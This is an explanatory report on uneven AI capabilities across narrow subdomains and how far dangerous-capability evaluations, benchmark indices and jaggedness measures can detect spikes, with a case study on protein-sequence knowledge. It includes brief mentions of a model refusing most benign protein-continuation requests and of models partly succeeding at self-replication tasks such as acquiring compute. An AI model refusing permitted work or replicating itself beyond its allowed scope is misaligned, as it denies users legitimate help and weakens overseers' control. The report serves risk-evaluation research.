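# Uneven AI capabilities in narrow subdomains and the coverage of risk evaluations

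## What risk evaluations measure and what an average hides

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The same model writes software, summarises research papers and answers chemistry questions, and some of the skills that make it useful could also help a person cause serious harm. Developers therefore test new models for dangerous skills, usually before release, and a British government institute has done so since November 2023. These tests, called risk evaluations or dangerous-capability evaluations, focus on a few broad domains, mainly biology and chemistry, cyber operations, and the ability to carry out long tasks without human help.

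A domain such as biology contains many narrower fields, or subdomains, such as predicting the structure of a protein and finding out why an experiment failed. A model can be good at one and poor at the other. It has a spike in a subdomain where it is much stronger than its general level, and a valley where it is much weaker. Evaluators cannot test everything, so they must decide which subdomains to test and how finely to divide them. Coverage is the share of risk-relevant subdomains that an evaluation tests, together with how thoroughly it tests each.

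### From a threat model to a release decision

An evaluation starts from a threat model, which is an explicit account of who could cause a harm, how a model could help them, and what stages they would go through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, contains two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to produce a weapon of a known type. CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team that wants to develop a new type and would normally need one of a few world-leading specialists. Each has a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which Anthropic has promised stronger safeguards. A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic training, and the CB-2 threshold if it can replace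 the specialist.

Evaluators measure these abilities with proxy tasks, which are safe but need skills similar to those used to build weapons. In one of Anthropic's exercises, five biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease, and independent specialists graded the plans. In another test, the model analysed and designed RNA sequences, and Anthropic compared its results with those of 57 people who work in machine learning for biology. Anthropic also uses red teaming, in which experts deliberately try to get dangerous help from the model, and uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance.

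For some of the tests, Anthropic treats a certain score as notable. On a set of virology questions with images, that score was the human expert average of 0.221, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Such a result is evidence about whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, but does not settle it. Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. It treated this one as if it had and applied the matching safeguards, including software that screens conversations in real time. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2 because of weaknesses that testers had observed. This is a bottleneck argument: a model that fails at a necessary stage cannot complete the whole task.

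The decision that follows can be more than a plain yes or no. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the next version as one model with two forms of access. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users, while organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos. Anthropic sets out its tests and reasoning in a system card, a report it publishes with a model. It also issues periodic risk reports on all its models and their safeguards, and in each new system card it explains whether the latest model changes that assessment.

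Older industries follow a similar sequence, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Threat models belong mostly to identification, and capability tests supply evidence for analysis. "Evaluation" here is the later step, when an organisation judges the risk against criteria it set during planning. People who work on AI use the same word for the test itself, which makes it easy to mistake a score for a judgement about risk.

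The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) follows much of this process but leaves the release decision to the developer. It tests models to inform governments and had studied more than 30 by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its methods include question sets that software can grade, long written tasks, and simulated computer networks that a model must work through alone. For chemistry and biology, AISI wrote two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each and had people with doctorates or equivalent experience answer them to provide a human baseline for the models. It keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret.

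All such scores depend on elicitation, the effort that testers spend on prompts, tools and computing budget to bring out a model's best performance. AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model, which raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. AISI concedes that it may therefore underestimate what models can do at their best. A model that refuses to answer also scores badly on questions it could have answered, so Anthropic ran several of its biological tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training. A low score in one subdomain may reflect refusals or weak elicitation rather than weak ability.

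### Where general scores enter

A general capability benchmark scores a model on a set of tasks to measure what it can do. A risk evaluation has to establish what difference that ability would make to a particular actor. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says that a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. For example, an explanation of a laboratory method may be useful to a well-equipped laboratory but of little use to a novice without materials. Evaluators should therefore name the harmful outcome, the actor and the actor's existing resources before measuring what the model adds.

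An outside evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release shows the gap between the two kinds of measurement. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, those with results a tester can check. METR still thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research, which was the relevant threshold. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of these findings before METR signed off on it.

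Risk decisions still use aggregate scores, which average or otherwise combine results over many tasks. There is a fair reason for this, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Researchers call the shared component of performance the general factor. If it fully explained performance, one aggregate score would be enough for every subdomain.

A model's overall capability can affect whether it gets the full set of tests. Anthropic may omit laborious methods such as uplift trials for models that "do not push the frontier", reasoning that the results would be unlikely to change the risk assessment. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier. But when a model is "significantly more capable", Anthropic must discuss how it affects the company's previous risk report, according to *Section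 2*, an online summary of the risk chapter in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic also considers overall capability when it compares a new model with an old one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins the risk summary by stating that the model is "not more capable overall" than Fable 5, then turns to Fable 5's risk rating. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities because it was generally more capable than predecessors that Anthropic had already treated that way. The risk chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview includes an in-house version of the ECI, a public index of general capability.

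Anthropic does not rely on general capability level alone, since the same documents also report tests in separate risk areas. Some comparisons are also better because they are narrower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reaches its conclusion on chemical and biological risk by comparing the model with Mythos 5.1 across the tests for that domain, including several weaknesses that the two models share.

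### Three models with the same average

Suppose an evaluator scores three models from 0 to 100 in each of ten subdomains. The ten tests are equally hard for people, and a score of 90 on any of them would indicate a dangerous level of skill.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first nine subdomains | 70 | 77 | 67 |
| The tenth subdomain | 70 | 7 | 97 |
| Average over all ten | 70 | 70 | 70 |

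Only model C reaches the dangerous level, and the average does not show this. If the evaluator leaves out the tenth subdomain, the averages are 77 for B, 70 for A and 67 for C, so the only model with a dangerous spike scores lowest and looks like the natural candidate for lighter testing. An evaluator who picks five of the ten subdomains at random has a 50% chance of missing the spike. If C is the successor to A, its developer would be wrong to give it A's risk rating, even though the developer could truthfully report that C is no more capable overall.

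Publishing the spread of the scores beside the average helps only in part. The standard deviation is 0 for A, 21 for B and 9 for C, so it is largest for B, the model with the valley. Like any single index of jaggedness based on spread, it shows how uneven a model is but not where or in which direction.

Comparing raw scores across subdomains also assumes that the tests are equally hard. On AISI's question sets, the human experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. A model that scored 45% on both would look equally capable in both, but would be ahead of the experts in biology and behind them in chemistry. Raw scores from different subdomains need a common baseline before anyone can call one of them a spike.

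### Two kinds of error

An evaluation that misses a spike understates risk. The developer releases model C with safeguards fit for model A, and nobody has reason to look at the tenth subdomain until somebody uses the model's ability there. In the Google DeepMind paper *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that tracking only the floor of general ability leaves society open to spikes it did not foresee. They think the floor still matters, because a rising floor makes dangerous spikes more likely and complex harmful acts draw on several skills at once.

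An evaluation can overstate risk if it misses a narrow area where a model is weak. AISI tested self-replication, the ability of a model to copy itself to other computers, and by summer 2025 two models had success rates above 60% over 11 simplified tasks. The strongest models did best on early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and stay there. The overall rate alone would make them seem closer to full self-replication than they were. Developers can also create such weaknesses on purpose. Opus 5 is comparable with Fable 5 on many evaluations, but the blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Opus 5* that it falls short of that level in the most worrying fields, in part because Anthropic avoided the relevant training.

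The same oversight can make a model look more dependable than it is. Users who see a model excel at a difficult task may assume that it can handle tasks that seem easier, which Morris and colleagues describe as overtrust. Relying on the model can then cause harm even if nobody misuses it. Model B would be a poor choice for checking safety-critical work in its tenth subdomain, however good its average.

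Evaluations with incomplete coverage can miss both strengths and weaknesses in a system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes the gap as the behaviours and capabilities that matter in a given setting but that evaluators have not adequately characterised. The paper adds that uncertainty about them can weaken human control over a system even when the system has gained no new ability.

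### The origin of "jagged"

Uneven capabilities like these are usually called "jagged", a term from a September 2023 working paper on office work. When the paper appeared, there was almost no rigorous field evidence on how generative AI affected professionals, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). The journal version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), reports an experiment that randomly assigned 758 management consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. On one task that the researchers chose to be beyond those abilities, consultants with AI were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution.

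The "jagged frontier" was the line between the two groups of tasks. People could not see it because tasks that seemed similarly difficult fell on either side. GPT-4 is long out of date, so we can infer little about current models from the position of its frontier. The finding about people remains more relevant. Specialists working in their own field missed a weakness in the model and relied on it where they should not have, which made their work measurably worse.

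Morris and colleagues gave "jagged" a stricter meaning. They call a model jagged only to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human pattern, so a model that beats people by the same margin at everything counts as smooth, though it could still be dangerous. As an example, they placed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.99 standard deviations above the human expert average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles. The mean of the two figures is about half a standard deviation above the human baseline, but the model did not perform at that level on either test.

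*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was published in February 2026 with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It calls the capabilities of general-purpose AI "jagged" and concludes that a single metric can hardly capture them. In one study it cites, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. The report also says that test results depend heavily on the particular examples and prompts used, which makes it hard to prove with high confidence that a model cannot do a dangerous task.

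## How far a general score predicts a narrow one

A single score may be a good guide to how a model would do on a test that nobody has run, even though it cannot describe the model fully, if results on different benchmarks are closely correlated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how models ranked on pairs of public benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and only a little lower, at 0.68, for pairs from different categories. How models rank in coding is therefore a fair guide to how they rank in mathematics.

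### The case for one number

Psychologists have known of a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that those who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. A common measure of its strength is the share of the variation between people captured by the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation. This share is typically 40–60% in human testing and often higher for AI models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) put it at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) put it at 79% on twelve benchmarks, using 96 configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting) from a July 2026 leaderboard. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a general factor across 156 models on ten benchmarks.

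Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted each model's score on it from the model's average on the other eleven. For four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or tasks done with software tools, the average accounted for 77% of the variation in scores. A developer with limited time could reasonably doubt that a fifth or sixth narrow test would add much.

An index also allows comparisons between models that took different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the index that Anthropic adapted for its risk chapter on Mythos Preview, relies on item response theory, which, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark, so that:

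expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results for each model and sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. The index correlates well with most of its benchmarks, with a median correlation of 0.90 and a range of 0.46 to 0.96. These correlations are somewhat inflated because each benchmark contributes to the index it is compared with.

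### Old models, new models and size

Benchmarks agree partly because they compare models of very different ages. A 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost everything, so two benchmarks that include both will usually rank them the same way. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering a long span of release dates tend to correlate more strongly for this reason.

Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. When he removed the date trend from every benchmark, the share of the benchmarks' common variation that the factor explained fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the 95% interval for the fall included zero. The factor may also reflect model size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied models on an open leaderboard and argued that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for the number of parameters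 (the adjustable values inside a model). According to Zhu, adjusting for size in that data lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

A single general score is less useful for the comparisons that risk evaluators most need to make. To judge how dangerous a new model is, they usually compare it with its immediate predecessor and current rivals, and rarely with a model from three years ago. The models they compare have similar general scores, so differences between them in a narrow field depend less on general capability and more on what is particular to each model.

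Krakauer tested whether the general factor had weakened over time, using four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The first component captured 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models trained to reason at length. The second figure is based on just four models, and Krakauer accepts that it cannot establish a change. The drop could also have occurred because the best models were by then close to full marks on some of these tests, so there was little real difference between their scores to produce a correlation. Zhu's 79%, from newer models and mostly harder tests, suggests that the general factor is still strong.

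### What a correlation leaves over

Even when scores in a subdomain correlate strongly with the general factor, they can differ a lot from what the factor predicts. If the correlation is r, the factor explains a share r² of the variance in subdomain scores and leaves 1 − r² unexplained. The residuals, which are the differences between actual and predicted scores, therefore have a standard deviation √(1 − r²) times that of the subdomain scores.

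| Correlation with the general factor | Variance explained | Unexplained spread, in standard deviations of the subdomain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 81% | 0.44 |
| 0.80 | 64% | 0.60 |
| 0.73 | 53% | 0.68 |
| 0.46 | 21% | 0.89 |

Even at a correlation of 0.8, the unexplained spread is 60% of the original. Zhu's results show that the formula works on real scores. An average that explains 77% of the variance should leave a spread of about 0.48, and the typical error of his predictions was 0.474.

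For example, suppose a skill becomes dangerous at two standard deviations above the average model, and a new model is one standard deviation above average in general capability. If the subdomain has a correlation of 0.8 with the general factor, the best guess for the model's score there is 0.8 standard deviations above average. The dangerous level is 1.2 higher, which is twice the unexplained spread of 0.6. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the model has a 2.3% chance of reaching it.

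The risk is small in any one subdomain, but a broad domain contains many. With 40 such subdomains and independent errors, the model has about a 60% chance of reaching the dangerous level in at least one. Raising the correlation between general and narrow scores to 0.9 lowers that chance to 21%, which is still high for a serious hazard. In practice the errors would not be independent, since training that improves one kind of coding probably improves similar kinds. This makes a spike less likely overall, but an evaluator who finds one is more likely to find others in related subdomains.

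The calculation treats all of the unexplained spread as real differences in ability. Some of that spread is sampling error, because a short test can make a model look better or worse than it is. A surprising score is therefore a reason to test further before calling it a spike.

A correlation across models also cannot reveal a strength or weakness that they all share. If every model gained the same large amount in one subdomain, neither their ranking nor the correlation would change. Haznitrama and colleagues show how a general factor can coexist with a common weakness. They adapted three psychological tests for AI models and found that the models generally did worse with images than with text, while their small human comparison groups did not. In one test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid opening the same empty box twice. Several models scored close to zero on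 a hard version that used only images, even with a full record of their earlier moves. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added text, which contained no new information about the game. Eleven people averaged 0.90 without any record of their moves.

### Claudiness

Some of the variation that the general factor leaves unexplained is systematic. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch analysed the data behind its index, which then covered 39 benchmarks. The first principal component captured about half of the variance, much less than in the studies by Krakauer and Zhu. Epoch used a wider mix of benchmarks and estimated missing scores, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they do show that the general factor's share depends on which tests are included.

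The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they did well on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but poorly on vision and advanced mathematics relative to their general level. The top five were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the bottom five were all from OpenAI, which is why Epoch called the component "Claudiness".

Epoch used the result to contrast two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Both would produce similar benchmark tables. Epoch regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not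 become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product.

In a deep world, evaluators could fairly safely use a general score to predict performance in an untested subdomain. In a contingent world, they could do so only where developers had made the usual investments, and they would want to know what the training data had emphasised. Later evidence fits a mixture of the two. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude have been better at software engineering than their general scores suggest. Claude has been weaker in mathematics, but that gap may be closing, as Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores. A relative weakness in one version of a model is therefore poor evidence that the next version will share it.

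In Zhu's study, using three factors instead of one average raised the share of variation he could predict in the four work-related benchmarks from 77% to 81%. This gain appeared with linear prediction methods, which fitted the data best. With methods based on decision trees, three factors predicted less well than the average. The study suggests that adding general factors recovers only a small part of what a single average misses. Most of the rest is either noise or specific to the benchmark, and an evaluator can learn about the specific part only by testing for it.

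### Where an index misplaces a model

Specialised models are the extreme case, and Epoch warns that they may get low index scores even if they are very capable in their own field. A model's index score is the single level of capability that best fits all its results, so weak results in many fields outweigh a strong result in one. A model built to predict protein structures could be the world's best at that task and still have a low score, or no score at all if it could not be tested on at least four of the benchmarks.

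*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) repeats this warning, accepting that any single number loses information about a model's profile of strengths, but still uses the index to measure how far academic research on AI lags behind the best available models. It finds that the median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the leader at the time. It calls the index the "least-bad" option for this purpose. Release dates, for instance, cannot separate Claude 3 Opus from the weaker Claude 3 Sonnet, which came out on the same day, and expert rankings would give researchers too much discretion.

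That defence is sensible for a study of 12,668 papers, where misplacing a few models would hardly change the median. But a release decision concerns one model, so results from other models can't offset an error in placing it.

An index can also miss a field because it contains few tests of it. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It had to add 34 benchmarks for the cybersecurity index because the general index contained almost none on that subject, according to *Domain-specific ECI*. A jump in hacking ability would have affected the general score only if the model had also improved at something else. Epoch used the same approach in June 2026 to judge the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks.

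A model with 160 on the narrower mathematics index and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as Epoch would expect from a model with a general score of 160. The narrower indices only compare models with one another. Epoch scales each one to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they cannot show that all models are improving faster in cybersecurity than elsewhere. To measure that, an evaluator needs a fixed standard outside the models, such as human performance.

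### Measuring unevenness against people

Morris and colleagues use human performance as the baseline for what they call a jaggedness profile. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. They then limit the result to a range from −C to C, with C = 3 as their example. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these limited scores across N tasks:

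z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation, limited to between −C and C

J = √[(1/N) × Σ(z − average z)²]

A perfectly smooth model has a J of zero. The paper's Gemini example also covers a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, on the same mathematics contest (AIME 2025) and visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1).

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
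| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model has a lower J, so it is smoother by this measure. But it improved at both subjects, and J fell only because its visual score rose faster than its score in mathematics, its stronger subject. If mathematics had been the dangerous skill, a safety team watching J would have seen an improvement while the danger increased.

Morris and colleagues present the example only as an illustration of the method, and two tasks are too few to show much. With two tasks, J is half the distance between the scores. The human baselines also differ, with experts used for mathematics and people in general for the visual task. The mathematics score would probably have been much higher if the model had been compared with ordinary adults.

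The limit at C creates a more serious problem for risk evaluation. If a model scores 1 on nine tasks and 12 on a tenth, the formula records the 12 as a 3, which gives a J of 0.6 instead of 3.3. If the tenth score had risen from 3 to 12 since the previous version, J would not have changed. Morris and colleagues impose the limit because a task that no human can do may otherwise produce an infinite score. But tasks far beyond human ability are among those that a safety evaluator would most want to notice.

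Like any measure of spread, J also doesn't show which tasks stand out or whether they score above or below the rest. Testing more, narrower tasks can even make a spike harder to see. For example, if 99 tasks score 1 and one scores 3, J falls to 0.2. The full profile has none of these faults except the limit at C, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that reducing it to one number loses detail.

Someone still has to choose a profile's categories. Morris and colleagues consider lists based on human cognition, with roughly ten to twenty broad abilities, and lists of practical skills, one of which has about 14,000 entries. A long list is hard to use, but a list with too few categories can hide an unusually strong narrow ability. They suggest that the right list depends on the user, so the choice remains open for people who evaluate risk.

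They argue that a rising floor of general ability makes dangerous spikes more likely because specialised skills develop more easily on a stronger general base, but they report no data on this. The correlation between general and narrow scores gives a simpler reason to expect it. In the earlier example, a model one standard deviation above average had a 2.3% chance of reaching the dangerous level in a given subdomain. A model two standard deviations above average has a 25% chance, even though its abilities are no more uneven. A high general score is therefore a good reason to test more subdomains, but a modest one is a weak reason to test fewer.

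Morris and colleagues also discuss two views that differ from their own. The first is that unevenness may be temporary, if sufficiently advanced systems learn to remove their own weaknesses. They reply that monitoring it would still be useful in the meantime. The second is that unevenness may matter less in a model than in the finished product, where tools and the user interface change what people can do with it. This view matters for coverage because a calculator or a specialised program can make up for a weakness that evaluators found when they tested the model alone.

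### Combining the strengths of several models

Another model can also succeed in a narrow area where one model is weak. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured how much people could gain by choosing the best of 21 models for each question. They ran every model ten times on each question in 16 benchmarks, mostly on coding but also on reasoning, medicine and other subjects. They then calculated the accuracy of an ideal selector that always picks the model most likely to succeed. All eleven authors list an affiliation with Martian, which sells model-routing technology, so they have a commercial interest in showing large gains.

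Accuracy averaged 82.4% for the best single model on each benchmark and 88.8% for the ideal selector, which implies a 36% reduction in errors. Fowler and colleagues report a 54% reduction because they average the reductions on the 16 benchmarks. Benchmarks with few errors left raise that average considerably. On a C++ coding test, accuracy rose from 95.1% to 99.3%, which removed 86% of the errors. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models carry out tasks through a command line, it rose from 40.8% to 49.0% and removed only 14%.

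According to the paper's subtitle, benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. That number comes from a more generous set-up, in which every model gets ten attempts at each question and a perfect judge picks out a correct answer at no cost. Real judges make mistakes and cost money, as Fowler and colleagues acknowledge. The ideal selector is also unachievable in practice, because it needs to know in advance each model's chance of success on each question. Fowler and colleagues corrected for luck, which would otherwise have made the selector look better than it was, but they used only ten runs, and their simulations suggest that the simplest correction needs about 50.

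Even so, the smaller gain is evidence that capabilities vary from one question to the next. The best model on a benchmark still fails on some questions that a weaker one is more likely to answer correctly, so neither an overall index nor a single benchmark score fully shows which model is better at what. A person seeking help with a harmful project can also switch between models and use each where it is strongest. Separate evaluations of each model, however thorough, would not measure what that person could achieve with all of them.

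## Proteins: sequence knowledge, structure prediction and design

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Each of the 20 common amino acids has its own letter, so biologists can write a protein as a string of text. A language model might learn something about these strings as it does about English, but scores on general tests are a poor guide to which models have. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave 22 language models the beginnings of little-studied proteins and asked for the next amino acids. Six recent Claude models did better on real proteins than on scrambled ones, and the two newest did far better. Models from other developers showed at most a trace of this ability.

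### Predicting the next amino acid

Tu chose obscure proteins because it is impossible to tell where a model learned the sequence of a famous one. Most frontier models can recite the sequence of green fluorescent protein, a common laboratory marker, but it appears in so many papers that they could have learned it from ordinary scientific writing or from a sequence database.

The test used 668 proteins from bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms, in 167 families whose function is unknown. No family had a solved structure or more than three papers about it, and no protein had a close relative in UniProt, a large public database of sequences. Tu cut each protein at five points and had the model write the next ten amino acids after each cut, with its thinking at the lowest setting. Tu scored only the first amino acid.

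Tu then repeated the test on a shuffled copy of each protein, with the same letters in random order. Random guessing among 20 letters would be right 5% of the time, but a model can beat that by always naming a common amino acid, or by naming the letter that occurs most often in the part it has seen. Both strategies work about as well on the shuffled copy as on the real protein. Only knowledge of the order of amino acids in real proteins gives a model an advantage on the real one, so the difference between the two accuracies measures that knowledge. Opus 5.5 was right 34.9% of the time on real proteins and 7.5% on shuffled ones, a difference of 27.4 percentage points. Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones.

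| Model | Gain on real over shuffled proteins, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B (protein specialist) | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B (protein specialist) | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Five GPT models from OpenAI | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| Two Gemini models from Google | 0.9 to 1.1 |
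| Seven open-weight models | 0.0 to 1.9 |

The two specialists in the table are protein language models, which learn only from sequences. Both read a protein from left to right, as a chatbot reads text, so the comparison with them is fair. The comparison is less fair to specialists that normally use both sides of a gap in the sequence. One of these, ESM-2, gained 7.0 points when it was given only the left side and 34.6 when it was given both. Fable 5.2 gained more than that from the left side alone.

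The other general models could have scored low because of how Tu asked the question. Tu therefore also had models continue the raw text of a protein file, without chat instructions, where their developers allowed it. The GPT, Gemini and open-weight models still scored near zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 97% of these requests, and Tu left it out of the results rather than treat its refusals as a lack of knowledge.

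Almost all the variation in gains lies between one developer's recent models and everyone else's, whereas the general factor would lead an evaluator to expect similar gains from models with similar overall scores. Even within the Claude family, the gain rose from 0.9 points in Opus 4.6 to 8.9 in Opus 4.7, fell slightly in Opus 4.8, and later rose sharply twice. Epoch's "contingent" explanation, in which abilities depend on what developers choose to train, predicts this pattern.

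### Evidence about the training data

If the Claude models learned from sequences, they should do better on protein families with more known sequences. Tu added 90 smaller families, some with as few as 20 known proteins, and found that the latest Claude models did better on larger families, as the specialist models did. The Claude models also succeeded on families that had no published papers about them, so scientific writing is unlikely to be the source of their knowledge.

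As a further check for simple memorisation, Tu and Leo Tianlai Chen tested the models on 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training data ended. None matched an earlier relative at half or more of its positions. The latest Claude models could still predict them, so they must have learned patterns that carry over to new proteins. But the sample is small, and the new proteins may have more distant relatives in the training data.

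Tu inferred the training data from the models' answers. This evidence is indirect, but the results are hard to explain otherwise. They do not show how much sequence data Anthropic used or what it hoped to gain.

The evidence also does not show that outsiders discovered an ability Anthropic had missed. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 already included the comparison with human specialists on analysing and designing RNA sequences, a neighbouring skill. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, TecStudio's *Anthropic lança Mythos 5.2, versão avançada do Fable* (2026) reported that the model had beaten AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's well-known structure-prediction program, on a protein-modelling task. Both results concern the same broad area as next-amino-acid prediction, though neither measures it. Tu's contribution was to run many developers' models on one test and trace the difference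 to sequence data.

### From sequence to structure

Knowing which amino acid is likely to come next is different from knowing where each one will sit in the folded protein. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested structure prediction in 12 coding agents (models that can write and run programs) from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The agents had to predict the position of every atom within a fixed time, without using other neural networks such as AlphaFold.

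The proteins came from CASP16, the 2024 round of a contest in which organisers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public. The score, GDT_TS, compares a predicted structure with the real one. After a computer lays one over the other, it counts the percentage of amino acids that lie within a certain distance of their true position, using four distances: 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre). The score is the average of the four percentages:

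GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A prediction that places 25% of the amino acids within 1 ångström, 45% within 2, 70% within 4 and 88% within 8 scores 57. Structural biologists informally regard a score of about 90 as competitive with a structure measured in the laboratory.

The best agent, which used Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 when it could search databases of known sequences and structures. Without them, its average fell by more than half, to 24.1. The databases help mainly when they contain a template, the known structure of a related protein, which an agent can copy and adjust. Agents with database access came near AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold2, when a close template existed, but averaged less than half of AlphaFold 3's score when a search found none.

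Both models in that last comparison faced the same proteins, so the difficulty of the targets cannot explain the gap. The 56.9 average hides this weakness. An evaluator who tested only proteins with good templates would conclude that the agents had almost caught up with the specialist program, while one who tested only proteins without them would conclude that the agents were far behind. The result above AlphaFold2 at the Mythos 5.2 launch is compatible with both conclusions, since it concerned a particular modelling task and an older program.

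Zheng also found that the agents had trouble recognising their own best work. They could check an attempt with Rosetta, a long-established protein-modelling program, or with a traditional force field, a set of equations for the forces between atoms. Feedback from these tools identified the better of two attempts by the same agent barely more often than chance. An agent that can't tell a good structure from a bad one gains little from using more computing time to make more attempts.

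Zheng concludes that people have "totally underestimated" coding agents in this field, which is a reasonable reaction to general-purpose models scoring 56.9 without a folding program. For an evaluator, though, the size of the gap between the two conditions matters more than either score. It means "protein structure prediction" is still too broad a category unless the evaluator also states what the model may look up and how closely the test proteins resemble known ones.

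### Recall or reasoning

*Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, a December 2026 post by Jonathan Ouyang, disputes recent claims that specialised protein models are obsolete. Ouyang acknowledges that frontier models had beaten the best automated methods from the early CASP contests under similar conditions. But he notes that developers had since trained models on large amounts of biological data, so success might come from remembering known folds. Ouyang tested whether Mythos 5.1 could fold a protein as a human expert would, monitored its reasoning for signs of memorised answers, and concluded that frontier models rely on recall.

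Tu's figures support part of the premise. Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, gained 14.9 points in Tu's test, so the model Ouyang examined already had some knowledge of protein sequences. It had much less than Fable 5.2, and a finding about one version may therefore not hold for the next.

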